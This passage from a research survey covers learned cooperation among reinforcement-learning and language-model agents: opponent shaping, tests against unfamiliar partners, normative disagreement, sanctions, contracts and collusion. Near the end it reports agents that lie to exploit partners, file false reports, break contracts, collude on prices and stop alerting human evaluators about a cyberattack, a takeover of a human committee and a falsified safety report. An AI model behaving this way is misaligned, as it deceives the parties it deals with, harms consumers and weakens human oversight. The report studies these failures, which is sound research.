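| Prisoner's Dilemma | Same game | 1st of 9 |
| Matching Pennies | Same game | 2nd of 7 |
| Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma | 3rd of 7 |
| Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma | 5th of 7 |
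| Coin Game | Same game | 3rd of 5 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, DUOS averaged 2.18 per round against the other methods, ahead of a version of LOLA with 1.96. Much of this lead came from exploiting the naive learner, but DUOS would still lead narrowly without that pairing (1.93 to 1.83). Neither method's average is close to the 3 per round that mutual cooperation gives. M-FOS and SHAPER scored only about 1.4 each when they played each other.

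Against the naive learner, DUOS earned 3.96 per round and the learner 0.90. By the end, the learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. To test whether DUOS had shaped the learner, Lee and colleagues replayed the games with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start. The learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds, which is convincing evidence that its earlier cooperation came from the way DUOS changed its policy over time. But as with M-FOS, the learner earned less than it would have under mutual defection.

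DUOS had the best average among the four methods that played all five games, but Lee and colleagues left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they couldn't reproduce those methods' published results. Their SHAPER agent also fell slightly short of its target in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Coin Game, the rule that DUOS discovered was nearly identical to ordinary policy-gradient learning, so it didn't shape other agents. In Chicken, when the DUOS agent played M-FOS or SHAPER, neither side gave way and they mostly crashed.

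### Is its cooperation self-interested?

Two DUOS agents cooperated in 93% of rounds over a lifetime and in 99.8% at the end. Agents from different training runs also cooperated with each other. However, in self-play Lee and colleagues trained both agents on the average of their returns, whereas against every other kind of partner they trained the agent on its own return.

This amounts to a common reward, with each agent keeping half, well below the self-interest level of 3/4 in the running example. It would therefore produce cooperation even in the one-shot game, where agents cannot reciprocate or shape one another. So cooperation between DUOS agents is not evidence that self-interested agents would discover cooperation by shaping one another.

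Lee and colleagues justify this objective when they discuss a variant trained only in self-play. In a symmetric game where both agents always run the same rule, any change to the rule affects both of them, and the average return correctly measures the change's value to either one. That is a good reason for a developer to use the objective if its agents will mostly meet copies of themselves, but it doesn't apply to an owner who can change only one of the two agents. Lee and colleagues also describe the objective as one of common interest.

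Self-interest may still be enough to keep the cooperation going. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploiter trained specifically against DUOS earned only 0.078 more per round than tit-for-tat did against the same rule, so an owner would gain little by replacing a reciprocating agent with any exploiter this search could find. The experiments don't include a version of DUOS that credits each copy with its own return, so they don't show whether the rule can also reach cooperation without the common reward. M-FOS and the agents of Weis and colleagues are better evidence on this point because each agent trained on its own reward throughout, although a designer still chose the training partners.

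### Beyond two players

Almost all of these experiments involve two players, so an agent can direct its whole response at the co-player it wants to influence. Influencing a co-player is harder in a group. In the five-agent version of the running example, if one agent cooperates whenever a particular naive learner has just done so and the other three ignore that learner, the learner gives up 1 for each cooperative move and gets back at most 0.75, so it still learns to defect. At least two agents would have to respond to the same learner, each with k above 2/3. Each of them would also prefer to leave this to others, which is the second-order free-rider problem again.

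## Does learned cooperation survive unfamiliar partners?

Most of the collective returns reported so far come from agents that trained together. Those agents had millions of steps to adapt to one another, and a policy that works among them may fail with unfamiliar partners.

In the running example, an agent's training score is a poor guide to how well it does with unfamiliar partners. The table gives an agent's average payoff per round over a long game, for five policies and four kinds of partner.

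| Agent's policy | Copy of itself | Always cooperates | Always defects | Tit-for-tat, but defects first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Grim trigger | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The first four policies all earn 3 with a copy of themselves, so their training scores would be identical. The unconditional cooperator earns nothing against a defector. The last partner reciprocates cooperation but defects in the first round, so the grim trigger ends up in permanent mutual defection with it.

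### How Melting Pot tests agents with strangers

Melting Pot, the suite that supplied several of the games in earlier sections, is mainly a test of how agents behave with strangers. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, motivate it with a maker of self-driving cars. The maker doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so the cars must cope with both. The test works as follows:

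1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game. They may use any method, including one that shows agents their co-players' rewards during training.
2. They freeze the policies. Agents can still react to what they see during an episode, but their weights no longer change.
3. A test scenario fills some of the player slots with focal agents and the rest with bots from a background population, which the focal agents have never met.
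4. The score is the average return of the focal agents. The bots' returns don't count.

In "resident" scenarios, the focal agents are the majority and have to deal with a few unfamiliar bots. In "visitor" scenarios, they are the minority and have to fit in with the bots' conventions. A third type, "universalization", fills every slot with copies of one focal agent to see what happens if everyone behaves as it does.

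The test draws each focal agent independently, which penalizes a fixed division of labour. Suppose two of five agents have learned to clean the river in Cleanup and the other three only eat, as in some of Hughes and colleagues' groups. Five independent draws from this population contain no cleaner about 8% of the time. In the universalization test, a group made up only of copies of an eater would get no apples.

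Making bots by hand would be slow, so Leibo and colleagues train them with reinforcement learning. They reward a bot for specific events, such as removing waste, and then combine the learned behaviours with a few lines of code. One Cleanup bot, for example, cleans only while others are cleaning. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and over 80 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and 250 scenarios, and added games where players have different roles.

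### Agents trained to be prosocial did worse with strangers

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and in a prosocial version that trained on the group's average return. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In the Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, a game where players want to make the same choice but disagree on which, two of the prosocial algorithms did about as well in training as their selfish versions but came closer to random play in the tests. The prosocial agents had trained only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

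Cleanup was an exception because only prosocial agents did clearly better than random there. The selfish agents hadn't learned to keep the river clean, so they had no cooperative behavior to carry over to unfamiliar partners.

The bots usually earned more alongside prosocial agents, but the main score leaves out the bots' earnings, which is a serious gap in a test of cooperation. In the table above, always cooperating, tit-for-tat and always defecting each average exactly 2 against the three strangers, while their partners average 3.33, 2 and 0.67 respectively. A score based only on the agent's own payoff would rank all three policies equally, even though always defecting exploits its partners. Leibo and colleagues suggest reporting the bots' returns as a secondary measure. They don't use the collective return as the main score because it is always zero in the suite's zero-sum games.

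A score of 1 often represents the performance of an exploiter trained on the test scenario, but in Cleanup and the open version of Harvest, exploiters do badly because they are too selfish to sustain the apples. A score of 1 is therefore not an upper limit in these environments, and the 1.63 that Advantage Alignment agents reached in Harvest is impressive mainly in comparison with the other methods tested.

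### The 2023 contest

The protocol's largest trial was a public contest in 2023. According to Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) in *Melting Pot Contest*, it aimed to measure "cooperative intelligence", an agent's ability to reach its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. Teams submitted agents for Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, an eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma and a game about claiming territory. The organizers ranked 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight teams beat the best published baseline.

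The winning entry consisted of hand-written rules for each game, with a search algorithm for finding paths, a way to tell its own side from the bots, and a routine for dodging zaps. It did no learning, and its designers had improved it by watching it play and adjusting the rules.

High-ranking teams often left the bots with poor returns, most of all when the teams' policies were hand-written. In one recording, two focal agents eliminated the only bot and then divided the territory between themselves. This hardly fits the contest's own definition of cooperative intelligence, but the ranking counted only the focal agents' returns. The top two teams also ranked highest because of their results in a few games, and they did very badly in others.

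The scenarios were more familiar to teams than "held-out" implies. Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios, and Trivedi and colleagues concede that the final ones resembled these more than they had expected. For ten days, teams could also submit agents, see their scores on 12 of the 51 final scenarios, and revise, though they never saw the bots' code.

In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-examined the entries to find which abilities the scores reflected. They used the organizers' labels for the social skills each scenario called for, such as reciprocity or following a convention. For each entry, they estimated the chance of success when a skill was required, and a base rate for when it wasn't. Higher-scoring entries had higher base rates, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. Tešić and colleagues conclude that the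 leading entries may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation didn't matter.

This fits what the recordings showed, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. For every scenario, the model multiplies seven factors, one per skill, using the base rate as the factor for any skill the scenario doesn't require. Because the labels are sparse, most factors are the base rate, so an entry with high scores will tend to get a high base rate whatever it is good at. The model also predicted some entries' scores poorly, and Tešić and colleagues left those entries out of the comparison.

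A result on Melting Pot may not involve unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024), a method for agents that communicate, used four of the games without the test scenarios and trained every agent on the summed rewards. The self-interest level estimates in an earlier section also came from agents that had trained together. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on the contest's successor, which kept the emphasis on unfamiliar partners but switched to agents built on language models.

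### When two cooperative agents fail together

Cooperation with a stranger can fail when the stranger defects, but also when both agents are trying to cooperate and differ on what counts as cooperation.

Suppose two companies each train an agent to run a shared delivery network. The agents can follow either of two plans, and nothing gets delivered unless both choose the same one. The payoffs in this example come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021).

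| | Agent 2: richer plan | Agent 2: equal plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: richer plan | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1: equal plan | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Either plan could reasonably be called fair. The richer plan has the higher total payoff, 5 against 4, while the equal plan gives the worse-off agent more, 2 against 1. A third criterion, proposed by John Nash, is to maximize the product of the two payoffs. Both plans give a product of 4, but tossing a coin that both agents can see to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which raises the product to 4.5.

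In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the running example, mutual cooperation is best by all three criteria, so owners can train compatible agents without speaking to one another. Here, one owner might train for the highest total and the other for equality, which Stastny and colleagues call "normative disagreement". Nobody gains by failing to match, so this game isn't a social dilemma, and removing greed and fear wouldn't help.

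If the game were symmetric, with payoffs of 3 and 2 for one plan and 2 and 3 for the other, using a shared coin toss to choose the plan would satisfy every impartial criterion. Agents could still fail to settle on this solution. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA would fail to coordinate in this version too.

### Which methods failed

In an earlier draft, *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues ran LOLA 40 times on the repeated game, then compared agents from the same run with agents from different runs. Partners from the same run averaged 2.69 and 1.34 per round, while partners from different runs averaged 1.30 and 0.70, about half as much.

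Each LOLA run had settled on one of three patterns: always the richer plan, always the equal plan, or alternating between the two. If the agents had also learned to punish departures from their own pattern, as LOLA agents do in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would punish a partner from another run for following a different one. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where there was only one pattern to learn, LOLA agents from different runs cooperated without trouble.

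The other method was approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. It trains one policy to cooperate and another to punish, and switches to punishment when the co-player deviates from the cooperative policy. The original version defines cooperation as maximizing the total return. Stastny and colleagues also built a version that penalizes inequality.

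| Criteria of the two agents | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximize the total | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both penalize inequality | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | – | 0.00, 0.00 |

Training the agents separately did almost no harm as long as they shared a criterion. When their criteria differed, they earned nothing, even though each would have cooperated perfectly with a partner that used the same criterion.

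The 2021 paper adds a harder case, a variant of the Coin Game. Some coins can be collected only by both agents together, and these yield the highest total reward but benefit one agent more. An agent that favors equality treats it as cooperative for the disadvantaged player to sometimes take coins for itself, while an agent that maximizes total reward treats this as defection and punishes it. Returns fell slightly when separately trained agents with the same criterion were paired, and sharply when their criteria differed.

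### Adapting to the co-player's norm, and what it costs

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give an agent a set of acceptable criteria instead of one. The agent starts with one of them and then follows two rules:

1. If the co-player seems to be following a different criterion from the set, choose again at random from the set.
2. If the co-player's behaviour fits none of them, treat it as defection and punish it.

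In the delivery game, these agents failed to coordinate only when their sets did not overlap. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit. The draft shows this with a simpler procedure, in which agents announce their sets in advance and pick at random from the overlap. If there is none, each follows its own favourite.

| | Agent 2 insists on the equal plan | Agent 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 insists on the richer plan | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
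| Agent 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which insisting benefits an agent only if the other gives way. When agents are flexible about the plan, their conflict therefore shifts from which plan to choose to how stubborn to be. If both plans gave each agent a payoff of 1, an agent could accept either without losing anything.

Stastny and colleagues say that replacing a single criterion with a set that includes it leaves neither player worse off. That holds when the co-player insists on one criterion, but when the co-player is already flexible, agent 1's payoff drops from 4 to 3 if it becomes flexible too. An owner who expects flexible partners therefore has a reason to deploy an agent that insists on one criterion, just as an owner who expects cooperators has a reason to deploy a defector.

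The method also assumes that agents know each other's rewards and that someone has listed the acceptable criteria beforehand. The agents' owners could avoid the problem by agreeing on one criterion before training, but Stastny and colleagues expect full agreement to become impractical as systems grow more complex.

### Working out what a stranger wants

An agent that doesn't know its partner's criterion could try to infer it. A common approach, described by Du and colleagues, is to prepare a policy for each of several partner types, classify a new partner by its past actions, and use the matching policy. This works only if the new partner resembles one of those types. Du and colleagues regard exposing agents to sufficiently diverse behaviour as a core challenge, which is one argument for the mixed populations and random strategies discussed in earlier sections.

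Hierarchical opponent modelling and planning (HOP), which Yizhe Huang and others presented at the ICML conference in 2024, infers co-players' goals instead of fixed types. Its upper level keeps beliefs about each co-player's goal and updates them both during and between episodes. Its lower level predicts how a co-player with a given goal would act. A planner uses these predictions to simulate possible futures with Monte Carlo tree search, then picks the action with the best expected result. Huang and others report that HOP adapted to unseen co-players within a few episodes better than the methods they compared it with, and that it also did well with copies of itself.

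The delivery game shows how such inference works. Suppose agent 2 believes that its partner is equally likely to favour either plan and picks its favourite 90% of the time. If the partner picks the richer plan once, agent 2's estimate that this is the partner's favourite rises from 50% to 90%. A second such choice raises it to almost 99%. After the first observation, agent 2 expects a payoff of 0.82 from the richer plan and 0.36 from the equal one, so it gives way immediately.

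This solves the problem if the partner never adapts. If both agents reason this way, agent 1 starts with the richer plan and agent 2 with the equal plan. Each infers the other's preference from its choice and switches, so their plans again fail to match. The second observation cancels the first, which returns both to their original choice, and the cycle repeats forever with a payoff of 0. Choosing at random, as Stastny and colleagues' agents do, breaks the cycle, as would a planner that expects its partner to adapt too.

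Tests with pre-trained partners can show whether an agent can work out how an unfamiliar partner behaves, but they can't detect when two agents fail to do this with each other at the same time. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), for example, uses Melting Pot games such as Cleanup, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, but pairs its learners with teammates whose policies were trained beforehand.

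### What a convincing test would contain

A test of robust cooperation would need at least the following:

- **Partners from elsewhere.** They should come from other research groups, algorithms and training runs, and include defectors, unconditional cooperators, reciprocators with different conventions, and agents that adapt. Some should be exploiters trained against the finished agent, like those used to probe DUOS. Pant and Yu supply 101 policies that each cooperate to a fixed degree, which would be a cheap way to add simple partners.
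- **One attempt.** Designers should get no scores from the final partners until they have frozen their agents.
- **Games with more than one cooperative outcome.** A test made up only of Prisoner's Dilemmas can't reveal normative disagreement.
- **The partners' returns.** These should appear next to the agent's own, for each game separately. A useful reference is what the same partners earn alongside a purely selfish agent.
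- **Proof that cooperation matters.** If a selfish agent scores just as well in a scenario, that scenario says nothing about cooperation. A hand-written policy should also be among the baselines, given who won in 2023.
- **Different numbers of strangers.** An agent may hold its own among copies of itself with one newcomer and fail as the only newcomer.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet in full. Ten methods with five training runs each produce 50 policies. A two-player symmetric game then has 1,275 possible pairings, which is manageable. A seven-player game has about 232 million possible groups, so any test has to sample them, and its result will depend on which unfamiliar partners the designers thought to include.

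## Do the mechanisms work when the agents are language models?

Most agents in the experiments so far began with random policies and learned only from playing the game. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and before it plays, it has already been trained on text about bargaining, promises and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It still has a policy in the usual sense, but its observations are written descriptions and its actions are words, so it can also negotiate.

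A language model picks up social habits from its training text, which it may keep or drop during play. Like the agents of Weis and colleagues, it can adapt within a game while its weights stay fixed, because every move becomes part of the text it responds to. *Coopshift* (2026) compared 21 saved versions of models from seven families in seven social dilemmas. Some versions had only learned to predict text, while others had been through post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Reciprocity requires memory of past rounds, but in six of the seven families, seeing more past rounds reduced cooperation more after post-training than before it.

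Some recent language models follow a private incentive almost exactly when it is explained to them. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) let an agent choose between a safe reward of 0.35 and paying a cost k to uncover a fact that its partner needed. Uncovering the fact earned the team a total reward of 1, of which the agent received a share α. Helping therefore raises the agent's own payoff if α is above 0.35 + k. At k = 0.1, the agent needs a share above 0.45, although the pair gains from its help whatever the share. Across nine values of k, the share at which each model started helping differed from the predicted threshold by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8.

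Opus 4.8 also helped in 46.3% of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both could identify the option with the higher payoff. Fable 5 helped less often when it played the full game without a scripted partner. It helped 56% of the time when helping didn't lower its payoff, and only 6% at k = 0.15. Reward exchange changes the share α directly, so it should work on a model like GPT-5.6 Sol much as it does on simpler agents.

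### Ordinary training made the models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played against itself and learned from its own reward, using a version of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that is common for language models. The three games each lasted ten rounds:

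- A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4. The moves were called A and B, so that the models wouldn't simply recognise the game.
- Split No-Comm, a written version of the bargaining game that Duque and colleagues used for Advantage Alignment.
- Trust-and-Split, in which two agents divide ten coins after exchanging messages. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other. Private rock-paper-scissors hands decide who values the coins more, so the agents have to talk to find out.

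In Trust-and-Split, if both agents claim all ten coins, each gets five. An agent that values the coins at 1 therefore gains 5 by claiming them, while its partner loses 50. The temptation is so small that it would disappear if each agent passed a tenth of its reward to the other.

Even so, the models' cooperative habits from text didn't survive training on individual reward, and every model ended up greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all of their payoffs began above the level for mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the bargaining games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play and then collapsed, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed every coin.

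### What Advantage Alignment changed

Piche and colleagues then trained Qwen-2.5-7B with Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more helpful to its co-player when the agent has been doing well. They made two main changes for language models. They compared each game with others that had the same random events, rather than learning an estimate of the return. They also had agents play about half their games against earlier versions of themselves.

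The table shows average rewards per round in Trust-and-Split, where each agent earns 50 under perfect cooperation. The greedy agent was trained on its own reward.

| What the agent trained on | With a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | What the greedy agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

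Agents trained on the summed reward were the most cooperative but also the easiest to exploit. The Advantage Alignment agents cooperated somewhat less but lost little to the greedy agent. They weren't entirely fair, since they earned 44.9 against the summed-reward agents, which earned 37.1.

Two of the eight runs included in the averages ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The method also failed on another model, Olmo 3 7B, whose output became malformed in all three runs, though Piche and colleagues hadn't adjusted the settings for it.

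Removing the Advantage Alignment term brought back mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the agents still played against earlier versions of themselves. Weis and colleagues got cooperation from ordinary training by mixing learners with random fixed strategies, but an agent's own past versions evidently did not have the same effect. Piche and colleagues set the term's weight, β, to the smallest value that reliably prevented greed in each game. If β was too large, agents learned to do badly on purpose, because the term multiplies the two agents' advantages and the product is positive when both are negative.

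The study tested robustness by freezing one agent and training a new Qwen-2.5-7B to earn as much as possible against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, the learner began to win after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed falsely that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano ended similarly. Both models date from 2025 and ran with low reasoning effort, so a current model might not accept the same false claim. The learner found no way to exploit a frozen Advantage Alignment agent and learned to cooperate with it. This is the study's strongest result, because the learner was trained to maximize its own earnings.

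### One language model shaping another

Advantage Alignment needs both agents' rewards during training. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, avoided this by adapting M-FOS and SHAPER, which discover by trial and error how a co-player learns. Most language models lack SHAPER's recurrent memory, so the new method, ShapeLLM, writes that memory into the prompt:

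1. The shaping agent and a naive learner play a game for 20 rounds. The shaper sees the last pair of moves and a count of how often each outcome has occurred so far.
2. The naive learner, which sees only the last pair of moves, updates its weights.
3. They repeat this until they have played five episodes. The counts carry over from one to the next.
4. The shaper updates its own weights to increase its total reward over all five.

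Both agents were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a model with about 2 billion parameters, and each move was a single token (a word or part of a word). The table gives average rewards per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
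| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma fit the payoffs of the running example, where strict extortion earns at most about 3.67. The shaper got more than that, and its co-player got far less than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the co-player cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to nothing. It isn't clear why the co-player kept cooperating. One possible reason is that an agent that rarely defects gets little evidence that defecting earns more.

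The shaper earned between 3.95 and 3.99 whether its co-players began by cooperating about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time, so it didn't need initially cooperative co-players to exploit. Giving a naive learner a summary of past moves wasn't enough to make it a shaper.

Shaping helped both agents in the Stag Hunt. Without it, 90% of runs ended with both agents hunting the hare, while every run with shaping ended with both hunting the stag. The shaper could be purely self-interested, because hunting the stag together was also its own best outcome.

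In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents reached a mutually beneficial outcome only when the designers changed the shaper's reward. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper a bonus for mutual cooperation, so that it preferred this to exploiting its co-player. They also tried rewarding it with the sum of both payoffs, but then the shaper cooperated while the co-player defected. This may be because a shaper rewarded with the sum has no immediate reason to punish defection. In the running example, cooperating with a defector gives a sum of 4, while defecting gives 2. With the bonus, the shaper still has an immediate reason to punish, because its own payoff against a defector is higher when it defects.

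These experiments show that one language model can shape another's learning, and that a selfish shaper uses this to exploit the other model. The main experiments always paired a shaper with a naive learner, so they don't show whether two shapers would learn to cooperate, as M-FOS agents did.

### Shared resources and sanctions

Many experiments on shared resources use GovSim, a fishing game from 2024. As *Social Priors* (2026) describes it, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and each month the remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons. The agents can therefore each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), few of the models in the original study sustained the fish stock, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences.

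If so, models that know the limit should do better. In *Avalon-M1*, by Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), the agents in a similar fishing game knew the sustainable quota. They asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times that amount, and the stock never collapsed. The agents ran on a 120-billion-parameter model that Zarov and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on a common reward. Up to nine copies worked together on tasks such as building software, and all received the same credit for the result. The training did not include the games.

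Rewarding the agents jointly for their work didn't make the model cooperative in general. In a public goods game, agents contributed 49% of their money after 50 training steps, 81% after 100, 31% after 150 and 51% after 200. In a Stag Hunt that required six of eight agents to choose the stag, the share choosing it fell from 98% to 56%. The agents' written reasoning became more cautious about what the others might do (fear, in the terms used earlier), but selfish language (greed) didn't increase.

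Adding a punishment stage to the public goods game kept contributions at 94–97% throughout training, but other models respond very differently. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that punishment lowered contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20 but lowered those of language models by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Some of these agents punished whoever contributed most conspicuously, which would explain the drop.

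An agent can also misuse sanctions on purpose. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let agents report rule-breakers, and any report removed its target from the game. Half the agents were versions of Qwen3-Next-80B trained on harmful data unrelated to the games, such as bad advice and insecure code. In two competitive games, where agents advertised products or ran rival chatbots, these agents filed false reports against competitors, and honest agents were removed nearly as fast as rule-breakers. In a fishing game, the same models' reports were mostly accurate, probably because an overfishing rival also harmed the agent that reported it.

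Ye and Steinhardt's best remedy gives each agent a reliability score and imposes increasingly heavy penalties for repeated false reports. It removed half as many good agents while removing bad ones just as successfully. It relies on another language model to judge who broke the rules, so, like formal contracts, it needs a trustworthy outside monitor.

Agents that write their own rules may still vote them down. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents in a GovSim fishery wrote rules as short programs and voted on them. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, they readily proposed rules that would remove members but almost never passed them.

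### Contracts in words

The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues had one adjustable number, but language models can negotiate the terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two Qwen-3 models (with 30 and 235 billion parameters), two Llama models (Scout and Maverick), Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1, all prompted without further training. In the game, two players cross a board of coloured squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each move. Reaching the goal is worth 20 points, and each chip left over is worth 5. In one version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves, but can break the promise.

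On some boards, Red can reach the goal alone and score 70, while Blue scores nothing without one red chip. Supplying it would lower Red's score by 5 points, so a selfish Red refuses. If they sign a contract that transfers 10 points from Blue to Red when Blue reaches the goal, Red ends with 75 and Blue with 65, which gives Red a reason to supply the chip as promised.

Wyse and colleagues compared payment contracts of this kind with contracts for specific moves, expressed either as structured data that a program enforces or as a conversation that another language model interprets. They report that contracts can improve on ordinary trading, which worked poorly on the unequal boards. All the games paired a model with a copy of itself, so the results don't show whether different models would agree on terms.

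Enforcement still matters when the contract is in plain language. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that agents broke their contracts when it was convenient. Forbidding this in the prompt, or pointing out that the parties would meet again, reduced violations but often lowered the agents' payoffs substantially. The agents also negotiated worse than a simple rule that makes gradual concessions.

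### When cooperation harms outsiders

Suppose the two agents in the running example set prices for competing shops. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other. If both keep prices high, their collective return rises from 2 to 6, but customers pay more and some stop buying. If customers lose 6 as a result, the shops and customers together are worse off by 2. The price of anarchy for the shops is still 3, so by this measure, healthy competition would be a failure.

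Learning agents can arrive at high prices without being told to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews studies in which independent Q-learners settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating, although this depended on the timing of their moves and on what they could observe. Customers pay more whatever the cause, but high prices alone don't prove that the agents were punishing price cuts. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners could also cooperate because they explored too little.

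Language models may make collusion easier. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that Q-learners often need long training and that competitors may exploit them, while language models can set prices from written instructions. Ye and Steinhardt cite work by Fish and others in which language-model pricing agents competing for profit settled on high prices that harmed consumers. *Institutional AI* describes language-model firms that divided markets between them without communicating directly.

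Most of this evidence comes from simple markets with identical or nearly identical agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion survives when firms use different models, prompts and information. Customers would benefit if collusion broke down, so the failures to cooperate with strangers described in the previous section can sometimes be good.

Collective return is a reasonable goal in Cleanup or Harvest, where nobody outside the group is affected. In a market, the same goal rewards a cartel, and the remedies in this report would help firms sustain one. A contract that fines defectors becomes a price-fixing agreement, and a reciprocal agent keeps its price high only while its rival does. Researchers can add outsiders' gains and losses to the measure, but this doesn't give the firms a reason to care about them.

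Zarov and colleagues' model shows that the benefits of a common reward can be narrow. In a game with two teams, agents spent 56% of their tokens against the other team after 50 training steps and 10–12% near the end of training. But they kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team. A fund that would have benefited all eight agents never received more than 1%.

The agents also became less likely to report problems to outsiders. In one scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. None took part, but the share of runs in which any agent alerted the human evaluation team fell from 77% to zero. Reporting fell sharply in a second scenario, about taking control from a human committee. In a third, about a falsified safety report, it fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. They didn't test this, and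 they had no comparable model trained on individual rewards, so the common reward may not be the cause.
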